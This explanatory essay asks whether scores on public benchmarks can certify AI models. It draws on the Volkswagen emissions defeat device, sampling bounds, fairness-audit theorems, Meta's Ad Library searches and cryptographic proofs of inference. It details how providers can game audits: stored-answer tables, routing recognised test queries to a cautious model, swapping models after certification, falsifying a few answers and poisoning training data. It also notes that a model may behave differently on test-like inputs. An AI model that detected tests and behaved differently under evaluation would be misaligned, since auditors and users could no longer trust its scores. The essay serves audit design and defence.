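# Can a benchmark of publicly known queries certify anything about a model?

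## What must hold for a test score to certify a model?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote the scores to show how capable or safe their models are, and customers and regulators use them to judge how a model will behave once people rely on it. Many well-known benchmarks are public, so a developer can read the questions before finishing the model. Car regulators had the same problem with exhaust emissions tests, which manufacturers knew in advance, and the best-documented case is Volkswagen's.

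### The Volkswagen case

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of evading its emissions tests. The company's diesel cars met the legal limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the standard. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, with software that turned on the full emissions controls only during a test.

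Volkswagen's software could detect the emissions test because the test never changed. A technician places the car on rollers and drives it through a fixed speed profile. The main US profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine controllers' code in *How They Did It* and noted that the test conditions are "both standardized and public", which lets an independent party repeat the test fairly but also lets a manufacturer prepare for it. If the engine started within certain ranges of temperature and air pressure, the controller began in its clean mode. It then checked the distance covered over time against stored upper and lower limits for up to seven driving profiles, several of which closely match official test cycles. Once the car had gone outside the limits of every profile, the controller could rule out a known test and switch to the settings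 Volkswagen preferred for ordinary driving. The detector could safely mistake ordinary driving for a test, because running clean for a few minutes on a real road did the company little harm. Only the opposite mistake, polluting during a test, would have exposed the cheating.

Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015), a briefing for the US Congress, records that neither the manufacturers' own tests of cars in use nor the EPA's laboratory spot checks indicated a problem. The evidence came from West Virginia University, where Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, yet both stayed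 below it on the official cycle in a California state laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the gap, because the road measurements began with warm engines, which normally pollute less. The third car mostly met the standard on the road but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural routes. The team did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The road tests showed that the laboratory results did not hold in driving, but not why, and Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault that a recall would fix.

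Europe then changed its testing, as officials had begun preparing to do years earlier. Since 1 September 2017, new car models have had to pass a road test as well as an improved laboratory test. EUbusiness describes the road test as a drive with random variations in acceleration and other parameters. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the European Commission's scientific service, reports that all of the roughly 90 tested cars approved under the new rules met the road limits, whereas most older diesels had emitted far more than their laboratory limits allowed. The road limits were looser than the laboratory limits, at first by a factor of 2.1, so the comparison somewhat favours the newer cars. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) states that a single road test at approval cannot cover the full range of traffic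 and weather, and calls for further tests of cars already in service.

### What a score is a claim about

The parts of the emissions case have counterparts in AI. The provider is whoever builds or serves the model and gains from a good result, as Volkswagen did. The auditor is whoever runs the test and relies on its result. A query set is the inputs on which the auditor tests the model, together with the scoring rule. The fixed drive on rollers was a query set of one long query. In a black-box test, the auditor sees only the model's answers, just as the EPA measured only what left the tailpipe.

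To certify a model is to support a claim about its behaviour beyond the tested queries, with a stated probability of error. This is more ambitious than a leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on a shared query set. US carmakers similarly need a "certificate of conformity" before they can sell a vehicle, and the certificate matters because it concerns emissions on the road, which nobody measures during the laboratory test.

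*New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy on that run is 90% by definition. The same 90% is only an estimate of its generalized accuracy, with a wider margin of uncertainty, because a different selection of questions might have produced a different score. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

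### The sampling argument

Statistics offers a simple route from the tested queries to the untested ones. Suppose the provider has finished a model and can no longer change it. The auditor then draws n queries at random from the population of queries that the model will meet, and scores each answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The true rate, p, is the share of acceptable answers over the whole population, which nobody can observe. The observed score is the average of the n results. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the probability that the two lie far apart:

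Pr( |observed score − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Let d be the probability of error that the auditor is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for t gives the margin:

t = √( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

The observed score on n queries lies within t = √(ln(2/d)/(2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − d. For n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, t is √(3.689/2,000), or about 0.043. A score of 90% therefore supports the claim that the true rate lies between 85.7% and 94.3%, by a method that is wrong at most one time in twenty.

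The margin does not depend on the size of the model or the number of queries it might eventually receive. Quadrupling the number of test queries halves the margin, and a query set as large as MMLU, a widely used benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, would reduce it to 1.1 points. Lowering the error probability to one in a thousand widens the margin at 1,000 queries only to 6.2 points.

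The guarantee depends on fixing the model before drawing the test queries. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on why neural networks perform well on new data, states the bound for test data that are independent of the training data, and its proof begins by fixing a single model. The model's n scores are then independent, each with mean p, like n tosses of the same biased coin. Hoeffding's argument requires both properties. It bounds the chance of a large total error by the expected value of an exponential of that error, and independence lets this expectation split into n factors, one for each query. Because each score has mean p, every factor is small enough for the product to shrink exponentially as n grows.

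If the provider can read the queries before finishing the model, the model can depend on them, and we can no longer treat each score as a toss with mean p. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 60% of all queries, and the provider adds stored answers to the 1,000 queries in the test. The chance of an acceptable answer on those queries is then 1, regardless of p, and the model scores 100%. An auditor who still applied the formula would conclude that the true rate is at least 95.7%. A longer test makes the problem worse, because with 100,000 stored answers the calculated margin falls to 0.4 points while the real error stays at about 40 points.

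Dwork, Feldman and colleagues trace the failure to the same cause in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. The average over a sample stays close to the true average for any fixed function, but this is no longer true if the function may depend on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, for any one model, few of the possible query sets would mislead an auditor. It does not protect an auditor who takes one query set and lets the provider choose the model. The wider margins for generalized accuracy do not fix this, because they allow for luck in the choice of questions but not for a provider who has read them. A model whose provider studied the test may still be as good as its score, but the score is no longer enough to establish that.

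A separate condition is that the test queries must be drawn at random from the right population. The US emissions cycle would have failed this condition even if the manufacturer had been honest, because one fixed drive that imitates an urban route is not a random sample of journeys.

### How a model comes to depend on its test

Tailoring means making a model behave better on the expected queries than on others, whether on purpose or not. It can happen in at least four ways, which call for different degrees of suspicion.

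Contamination, the presence of test queries or their answers in the training data, can happen without anyone intending it. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, and public benchmarks are on the web. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that evaluators neither know nor control what the training data contained. A weaker model can then outrank a better one because it trained on more material similar to the test.

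A developer may also tune a model to a known test. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, imagines a contest for systems that give cooking instructions. The organiser publishes the safety questions in advance, including one that asks whether to take french fries out of boiling oil by hand. Every contestant makes sure its system answers these questions safely, so every system shows zero risk, but nobody learns how the systems handle other kitchen hazards. This can happen without dishonesty, because fixing the faults a test reveals is ordinary engineering. Keeping whichever version scores best has a similar effect, even if no one looks at the questions.

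Like Volkswagen, a provider can deceive without improving its product if it can tell the test apart from normal use and behave differently in each. Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into a part that monitors conditions and a part that modifies behaviour. A company that serves a model over the internet could build both parts in ordinary software around the model, for instance by sending queries it recognises to a more cautious version. A deceptive provider also responds to scrutiny. Contag and colleagues found that some Volkswagen firmware from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, checked the angle of the steering wheel as well as the driving profile. The EPA's formal notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering-wheel position among the inputs that "precisely track" the federal test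 procedure.

Finally, training could leave a model with one pattern of behaviour on inputs that resemble tests and another on everything else, even if no one at the provider wrote a detector. The provider might know no more about this than the auditor. Cars again provide a parallel, though a deliberate one. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found logic that cut back one pollution control 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, without comparing the drive to any known cycle. It relied on emissions tests being short. (Fiat Chrysler had earlier denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test.) Similarly, a model that reacts to the general style of test questions would pass on new questions in the same style. Hoeffding's bound would still hold for it, but only for test-like queries, and the auditor wants to know how the model behaves on the others.

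### Public, held-out and fresh queries

Who sees the queries, and when, determines how much of this dependence an auditor can exclude. If the query set is public, meaning that the provider can read it before the tested model is final, all four kinds of dependence remain possible and the sampling bound does not apply.

A held-out set is kept from the provider but used, unchanged, for many tests by the auditor. Machine learning competitions usually work this way. Google describes contests in which teams repeatedly submit models, see each model's score on hidden data, and are ranked on a leaderboard by their best result so far. NIST has started a programme that evaluates AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If nothing leaks, the provider cannot store the answers. But if the provider sees scores and revises the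 model in response, the model does not stay independent of the test set for long, as Hardt and Benjamin Recht warn in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

Fresh queries are previously unused queries that the auditor draws after the tested model is final. Hoeffding's proof requires this order, so the 4.3-point margin applies without adjustment if the auditor draws at random from the population that matters. The auditor can make the method of drawing public. Anyone can read the rules of the European road test, for example, but a carmaker cannot know the traffic and weather of a particular drive in advance.

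### Whether to assume an adversary

Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford who helped to set up the British government's AI safety institute, takes the Volkswagen affair as a model for AI testing. His first principle is to "always assume your evaluation setting is adversarial", and his second is that the test set should remain unseen. Both draw on experience with public competitions, including one on finding brain tumours in medical scans. A scoring rule that only penalised false alarms would have given full marks to a system that always answered "no tumour". The organisers closed such loopholes, and contestants found new ones. Gal offers the first principle as a working rule, not as an estimate of how often providers cheat. An auditor who sees only a score cannot tell an honest provider from one that cheats as Volkswagen did, and so has to plan for cheating.

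The history of machine learning is hard to square with that view. Statisticians advised researchers to lock their test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet, where popular ones drew millions of downloads. The field progressed anyway, and ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, supported steady improvement for nearly a decade under intense competition. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) repeats. Hardt does not dispute that benchmarks invite gaming, and thinks that training on web data now threatens comparisons between models too. But Hardt attributes the earlier success to the benchmarks' rankings of models, which held up on new data far better than the scores did. Reliable rankings are not enough for an auditor who has to certify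 a rate for one model, because that requires a reliable score.

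## What does a pass prove when the provider knows the queries?

### A table of stored answers

Suppose a provider can read every query in a test before finishing its system. The provider can then write an acceptable answer to each query and store the answers in a table. When a query arrives, the system looks for it in the table. If the query is there, the system returns the stored answer. Otherwise it hands the query to a second program, which may do anything at all. If Q is the query set, a(x) the stored answer to query x, and g the second program, the whole system is

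h(x) = a(x) if x is in Q, and h(x) = g(x) otherwise.

This system scores 100% for every choice of the second program, g. That program could be an excellent model, a model that is wrong half the time, or one that passes customers' private data to strangers, and the auditor would see the same answers. A perfect score on any finite query set that the provider knows is therefore compatible with any behaviour on other queries.

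The construction only requires the provider to know the queries, recognise them when they arrive and have acceptable answers ready. The provider can pay experts to answer hard questions once, and a table of answers to 1,000 questions is a small file. Training a model on the test questions can also store the answers inside the model, without a separate file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on cryptographic audits, gives the example of an insurer that sees the auditor's data in advance. The insurer could build a model that is highly accurate on those cases, and so passes an accuracy audit, but wrongly denies many other claims. The paper also finds that knowing part of the data can be enough.

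Every finite test, even a fair one, leaves the untested answers open, so logical compatibility alone is a weak objection. If there are 1,000 possible yes-or-no queries and the auditor tests 100, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to answer the rest, whether or not the provider knew the 100 in advance. A fair test is still useful because a bad system would rarely pass it. Suppose a system answers only 500 of the 1,000 queries acceptably. If the auditor picks 100 at random after the provider has finished the system, the chance that all 100 answers are acceptable is less than 1 in 10³⁰. But if the provider knows the 100 queries in advance, it can make sure they are among the 500, and the system will always pass.

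### What a pass is worth as evidence

The value of a pass depends on how much more often good models pass than bad ones. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a good model passes divided by the probability that a bad model passes. After a pass, the odds that the model is good are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of 2,000 models are good and that good models pass 95% of the time. Bad models pass 5% of the time, or always if their providers tailor them to the queries. Then 950 good models pass. If no bad models are tailored, 50 of them also pass, so 95% of the passing models are good. If half of the bad models are tailored, those 500 all pass, along with 25 of the other 500, and the share of passing models that are good falls to about 64% (950 of 1,475). If all the bad models are tailored, it falls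 to about 49% (950 of 1,950).

| Share of bad providers that tailor | Chance that a bad model passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a passing model is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 49% |

In the last row, a pass counts very slightly against a model, because good models sometimes fail and tailored ones never do. If the good providers tailored their models too, every model would pass, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, and the auditor's estimate would stay at 50%. Such a pass is tautological, because it would happen whatever the model was like, just as a tautology in logic is true whatever the facts are. The auditor learns nothing from it, and learns little from any pass with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

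A better test barely helps. Let s be the share of bad providers that tailor. Bad models pass with probability at least s, and good models pass with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s. Suppose half of the bad providers tailor. Even if the auditor improved the test until good models always passed and untailored bad models never did, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 1.8 to 2, and the probability that a passing model is good would rise only from 64% to 67%. Adding public questions to a benchmark can reduce errors due to chance, but it cannot raise the 1/s limit.

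The same formula shows why a public test can still be informative. If the auditor has good reason to think that only one bad provider in ten tailors, perhaps because penalties are heavy or inspectors visit, a pass raises the probability of a good model from 50% to 87%. But the auditor needs evidence other than the score for that estimate. Before 2015, Volkswagen's passes looked the same to the American emissions regulator as any other company's.

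### When the provider knows what would look suspicious

An auditor can use background knowledge to question a good score. A perfect result from a small developer might arouse suspicion, as might a lending model whose decisions satisfy a fairness rule but make no commercial sense. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) asked in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* whether such knowledge can expose a provider that gives the auditor different answers than it gives its users.

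They study audits for fairness, where the measure is usually demographic parity. This compares how often a model gives a favourable answer, such as approving a loan, to members of two groups. The disparity is the difference between the two rates:

μ(h) = Pr( h(X) = 1 | A = 1 ) − Pr( h(X) = 1 | A = 0 )

Here h is the model, X is a person's data, A is the person's group, and an answer of 1 is favourable. The disparity runs from −1 to 1. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call a model fair if its disparity is 0, and they write F for the set of all fair models. A second set, Hₐ, represents the auditor's background knowledge, or prior. It contains the models the auditor could reasonably expect for the task. For a service that removes harmful posts, for example, the auditor might look for public collections of labelled posts and expect any competent model to agree with most of the labels.

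The provider serves one model to its users and may show the auditor another. The auditor sees only the answers of the model it is shown, and checks whether that model belongs to F, the set of fair models, and to Hₐ, the set of believable ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add two assumptions to rule out trivial cases. The model served to users must belong to Hₐ, so that an honest provider is never judged dishonest. At least one model must also belong to both sets, because otherwise the auditor could declare the provider unfair without sending it any queries.

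By their Theorem 3.2, a provider that knows Hₐ can always appear both fair and honest. The proof is short. The definition of fairness is public, so the provider knows which models count as fair. If it also knows which models the auditor finds believable, it can choose one that is both, since at least one is assumed to exist. It then answers the auditor's queries as that model would and passes both checks.

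This proof uses almost nothing specific to fairness, so it works equally well if F is the set of accurate models or of harmless ones, as long as the auditor judges membership by the answers. It requires only that a good model could meet the auditor's standard and that the provider knows the standard. It doesn't depend on the number of queries, the type of model, or the assumption that the provider's real model is believable. Publishing a stricter standard in response to cheating therefore doesn't help the auditor, unless the standard becomes so strict that no good model could pass either.

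The theorem guarantees that a suitable model exists, but not that the provider can find one easily. A loan decision only requires a yes or no, whereas a believable answer to a hard programming task has to be a program that works. The provider must also recognise the auditor's queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that it can, as a worst case, and note that regulators usually have to announce their audits in advance. The theorem does not cover an auditor who can find out what ordinary users receive, which is how the West Virginia researchers exposed the Volkswagens. It also does not apply if the auditor's prior is secret, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then study auditors who hold private labelled data.

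### Audits that should survive a change of model

A provider can also cheat after the test, by replacing the model once it has answered every query honestly and received its certificate. The auditor can ask the old queries again, so the new model has to repeat the old answers, but it can behave differently on all other queries. By then the provider knows even the queries that were secret before the audit, so it can build the new model around them as it could around a public benchmark.

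In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) set out to design audits that work under these conditions. The auditor knows which family of models the provider uses, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The audit produces a set of queries S and an estimate of the disparity. Yan and Zhang call it manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the family that agrees with the audited model on S has a disparity within ε of the estimate. The provider could then switch to any of these models, and the estimate would still be accurate to within ε.

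Random sampling does not meet this standard, even though it gives an accurate estimate of the model the auditor tested. Yan and Zhang show why with an example, to which we have added numbers. One group has 800 members, and the provider's models can give them any pattern of answers. The models always refuse the other group. The auditor picks 400 of the 800 at random, finds that the model refuses all of them, and correctly estimates a disparity of 0. After the audit, the provider approves the 400 people the auditor did not pick. Every audited answer stays the same, but the disparity is now 0.5.

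Yan and Zhang hoped to do better by using what the auditor knows about the family of models. If the family is very simple, a few answers can reveal most of the others. In their best method, the auditor assumes that every answer will be the least helpful one possible, and chooses each question to leave the fewest further questions to ask. The audit stops when all the models that still fit the answers have disparities within 2ε of one another, and the auditor reports the middle of that range. No other deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. But finding the best question is computationally intractable, so they also give a faster randomised method that needs only moderately more queries.

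Knowledge of the family is useful only if the family excludes something. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, looked at providers whose models can fit any set of answers. For these, they derived the exact range of disparities that remains possible after an audit:

range = 2 − (share of group 1 in the audit + share of group 0 in the audit)

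The highest possible disparity comes from approving every untested member of group 1 and refusing every untested member of group 0, and the lowest comes from doing the opposite. The audited answers contribute the same amount to both extremes, so the range between them is the sum of the two groups' untested shares. If the auditor tests 10% of each group, the range is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Reducing the range to 0.1 would require testing 95% of each group.

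This range depends only on how many people the auditor picks from each group, not on which ones. An audit that chooses its queries cleverly can therefore do no better than one that picks the same number from each group at random. Godinot and colleagues call this theorem "No need to aim".

Real models cannot fit every possible set of answers, so Godinot and colleagues extend the claim to families that can fit any answers on a limited audit set and still follow a chosen rule elsewhere with a small error rate. Large models often have this property, since they can memorise their training data, even with random labels, and still perform well on new data. Their lower bound for this case is weak because its main terms cancel when the audit covers the same share of each group. Repeating the argument above and subtracting the errors gives a stronger bound. With two groups of equal size, a 10% audit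 and an error rate of 5%, a range of at least 1.62 remains. Random sampling leaves at most 1.8, so a better choice of queries could narrow the range by at most a further 0.18.

Godinot and colleagues also measured the effect on three standard sets of real data, covering students' exam results (395 records), criminal reoffending (6,172) and income (22,268). They trained linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, with 500 different settings in total. They audited a random 10% of each dataset and estimated how far the disparity could move without changing an audited answer. This range grew with the capacity of the model family, measured by how well its models could fit random labels, on all three datasets. It came close to the maximum of 2 on the student and income data. The effect was smaller on the reoffending data, where no family reached a high capacity.

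An honest provider that simply wants the most accurate model would tend to choose one that is easy to audit. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best on new data had fairly low capacity, and after an audit, the disparities these models could still have varied little. A dishonest provider could deliberately choose a model that is hard to audit. Godinot and colleagues found that in all but two of the twelve combinations of model family and dataset, the settings that were hardest to audit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the student data, the smallest of the three datasets.

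These are small models that answer yes or no about rows in a table, so the 1.8 is not a measurement of a chatbot. But the theorem depends on capacity, and large language models have far more capacity than a decision tree. Godinot and colleagues also point out that such a provider never has to lie to the auditor. It can train one model that gives the expected answers on the audit set and is optimized for some other goal on everything else, then serve that model to everyone.

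In the summer of 2026, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much unfairness a provider can always add after an audit of a given size, even if the auditor chooses the most useful queries. Let N be the number of people whose answers the provider would want to change in order to increase the disparity, B the number of people in the audit and s_max the size of the larger group. The provider can then raise the disparity by at least

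(N − B) / s_max

if B is smaller than N. Take 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, and a certified model that approves half of each group. To favour one group as much as possible, the provider would approve its 250 refused applicants and refuse the 250 approved applicants in the other group, which makes N equal to 500. If the auditor spends all 100 queries on these 500 people, the provider can still change its answers to 400 of them, and the disparity rises from 0 to 0.8. An auditor who wants the audit to be representative does even worse. A balanced sample of 100 applicants includes only about 50 of the 500, which leaves room for a disparity of 0.9.

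In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than these bounds allow, as expected, since the bounds assume a provider that can produce any pattern of answers. Larger audits reduced the increases in the experiments too, but never eliminated them.

### How few answers have to change

A provider does not need to replace its model to pass an audit, since it can simply change some of the answers that it sends to the auditor. The number it has to change is often very small. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a lower bound in their Proposition 1. Let d be the disparity that the auditor would have found with honest answers, ε the largest disparity that the auditor accepts, and n_min the number of audited people in the smaller group. A provider that would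 otherwise fail must change at least

m = ⌈ (|d| − ε) · n_min ⌉

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The proof looks at a single change. Switching one answer changes the approval rate of one group, by 1 divided by the number of audited people in that group. The disparity can therefore shrink by at most 1/n_min with each change, and the provider has to remove |d| − ε in total.

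In a balanced audit of 400 queries, each group has 200 members, so changing one answer shifts the disparity by 0.005. The provider has to change two answers to hide a disparity 0.01 above the accepted limit, and 20, or 5% of the answers, to hide an excess of 0.1. Unbalanced audits are easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 people belong to the smaller group, four changes are enough to hide the same excess of 0.1. The proposition only shows that fewer changes would not be enough, but in these examples the provider can reach the minimum if the smaller group contains enough answers that it can switch in the right direction.

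Such small changes are hard to notice. Suppose another source gives the auditor the honest answers to 20 of the 400 queries, and the provider cannot tell which 20. If the provider changes two answers, the chance that at least one is among the 20 is only about 10%. This is why Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit queries among many others, which forces the provider to falsify more answers.

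On a benchmark that measures accuracy, a model that answers 850 of 1,000 public questions correctly needs stored answers to only 50 of the questions it gets wrong to reach 90%. It would give its own answers to the other 950, including 100 wrong ones. The perfect score of the look-up system at the start of this section was a little suspicious, but a provider that inflates its model's score by 5 points can leave an ordinary pattern of errors.

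### The Japanese searches of Meta's Ad Library

Godinot and colleagues open their paper with a 2024 case in which the provider learned the auditor's queries by watching. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs a public database called the Ad Library, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. Japanese regulators were upset about the number of fraudulent ads, many of which promoted fake investments or used invented celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were searching the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company was dealing with scams.

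Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported what happened next on 31 December 2025, drawing on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce the text in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparently fraudulent ads from both the library and the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in the last week and none in the last four days. A member of Japan's governing party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. The report does not establish that the clean-up caused this decision.

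Meta then used the method in other countries. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), the full report as reprinted by the Philippine news site Interaksyon, cites a document about a large list of keywords for each country, which staff had built to imitate the searches regulators might make. According to the documents, verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by having to block some of them. In the few places where the law already required verification, Meta's own tests found that it immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%.

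Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library. He said that Meta also removes them from its platforms, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year, and denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

Stone is right that the deletions were real, which makes this case different from Volkswagen's. Nobody who searched the library saw a false result, and people in Japan were spared the ads that Meta took down. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge the whole platform. If their keywords turn up 100 scam ads and Meta deletes them all, the searches will come back clean, even though Meta has removed only 100 scam ads out of an unknown total. The fall in user reports is better evidence for Meta,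 because users report what they see, regardless of what regulators search for. However, that figure comes from Meta itself, and Stone did not attribute the fall to the searches. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission* that on 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta's failures to protect users from scam ads violate the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That view concerns scam ads in general, not the clean-up of search results, and Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

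## Does it help to prove which model was tested?

Much of the cheating described so far needs two models. The provider shows one to the auditor and serves another to its users, or it replaces the model after receiving the certificate. Cryptography can prevent both without forcing the provider to reveal its model, but it cannot stop a provider from building a single model to do well on the known queries and serving it to everyone.

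### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The provider puts the model, h, and a random string, ρ, through a public function and sends the auditor the result:

com = Commit(h; ρ)

A good commitment is "hiding", meaning the auditor learns nothing about the model from it. It is also "binding", meaning the provider cannot feasibly find a different model that fits the same commitment. A simple way to make one is to use a cryptographic hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint.

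A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In an audit, the statement might be that the provider holds a model that matches the commitment and answers at least 90% of the listed queries correctly. The provider can prove this without showing the auditor the model. If the statement is false, the provider will almost certainly fail to complete the proof, whatever it tries.

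*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to certify benchmark scores. The provider publishes a score, a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a proof that a model with those weights earns that score on a public data set. A user who later receives an answer can ask for a proof that the same weights produced it. Proofs take much longer to compute than answers, so South and colleagues suggest answering first and proving later, or proving only the answers that users challenge. If a provider secretly used another model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

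Together, the two kinds of proof show that the committed model produced the score on the listed queries, and that any answer with a valid proof came from the same model. The provider can no longer falsify a few answers during the audit, and it cannot switch models afterwards without failing a challenge.

Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. South and colleagues got as far as language models in the style of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a large model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a competing system and points out that a FlashProve proof by default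 checks only one token (a word or part of a word). A Sable proof covers a whole reply and takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the reply itself. It costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens to a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving the answers to 10,000 such requests would cost about $640, and checking the proofs would take one processor core a little over two days.

Sable does not yet hide the model completely, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public. Its proofs also cover only a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. On a standard text collection, this version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A certificate for the whole-number version would help users only if the provider served them that version.

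Special hardware can prove which model was tested with less computation. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor and the provider load the model, the test program and the data into a sealed area of a processor, which runs the benchmark and signs the result. A prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this only moves the trust to the chip maker, whose keys and firmware have to be sound.

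### A proof about one data set

South and colleagues describe their certificate as evidence that a model exists which earns the stated score on the data set. The table of stored answers from the previous section is such a model. A provider could commit to the table and give valid proofs that it scores 100% and that every answer to every user came from it. Zero-knowledge proofs also make the table harder to detect, because the auditor cannot inspect the model.

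In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Carter Luck and colleagues describe this gap with two predicates, which are conditions that a model either meets (1) or does not (0). The first concerns a particular query set S:

f(h, S) = 1 if model h meets the standard on S

The second concerns the distribution D, the source from which queries come:

F(h) = 1 if Pr( f(h, S) = 1 ) > p, for a new S drawn from D

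Here p is a probability that the auditor chooses. The auditor wants to know F, whether the model would usually pass on new queries from the same source. The zero-knowledge proof establishes only f, for the one query set that the auditor used. (Both predicates can also depend on the training data, which matters for some audits.)

Luck and colleagues then define a game. The auditor draws an audit set from D and shows it to the provider, which responds with a model and training data of its choice. A third predicate, L, stands for whatever the provider hopes to gain. For an insurer that saves money by refusing claims, L(h) could be 1 if the model refuses more than 90% of them. The provider wins if

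f(h, S_audit) = 1, F(h) = 0 and L(h) = 1.

The provider wins if the model passes the audit, would not reliably pass on new data, and serves the provider's hidden purpose. The game assumes perfect cryptography, so a provider that wins has not broken it.

A look-up table could easily win this game. An auditor might try to exclude it by demanding proof that the provider trained its model correctly with a standard algorithm, but Luck and colleagues show that this is not enough. Their simulated provider runs the training algorithm honestly, so its proof is valid. It manipulates only the training data, which it chooses so that the model behaves well on the audit set and badly elsewhere.

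The researchers tested this mainly on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, using six public data sets on subjects such as employment, income and credit. The provider knew the audit set of 1,000 cases (500 for the smallest data set), and the researchers measured the model's real performance on a separate 30% of the data. The most extreme model was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on new data from the same source. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the model had learned to give wrong answers on new data, which goes beyond overfitting. In the fairness audits, the disparity between two groups was close to 0 on the audit set and close to its maximum of 1 on new data. In another experiment, which used employment data as a stand-in for insurance claims, the refusal rate looked normal in the audit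 and approached 100% outside it.

Neural networks were harder to manipulate. On the employment data, they averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on new data over ten runs, which would still mislead an auditor who required 85%. But Luck and colleagues call their evidence on neural networks preliminary, and they did not test large language models.

Comparing the provider's training data with the audit set did not reveal the manipulation either. Two standard tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread, flagged none of the manipulated data sets in the reported experiments. The manipulated data resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did. Luck and colleagues also proved that a provider can always pass the test for averages.

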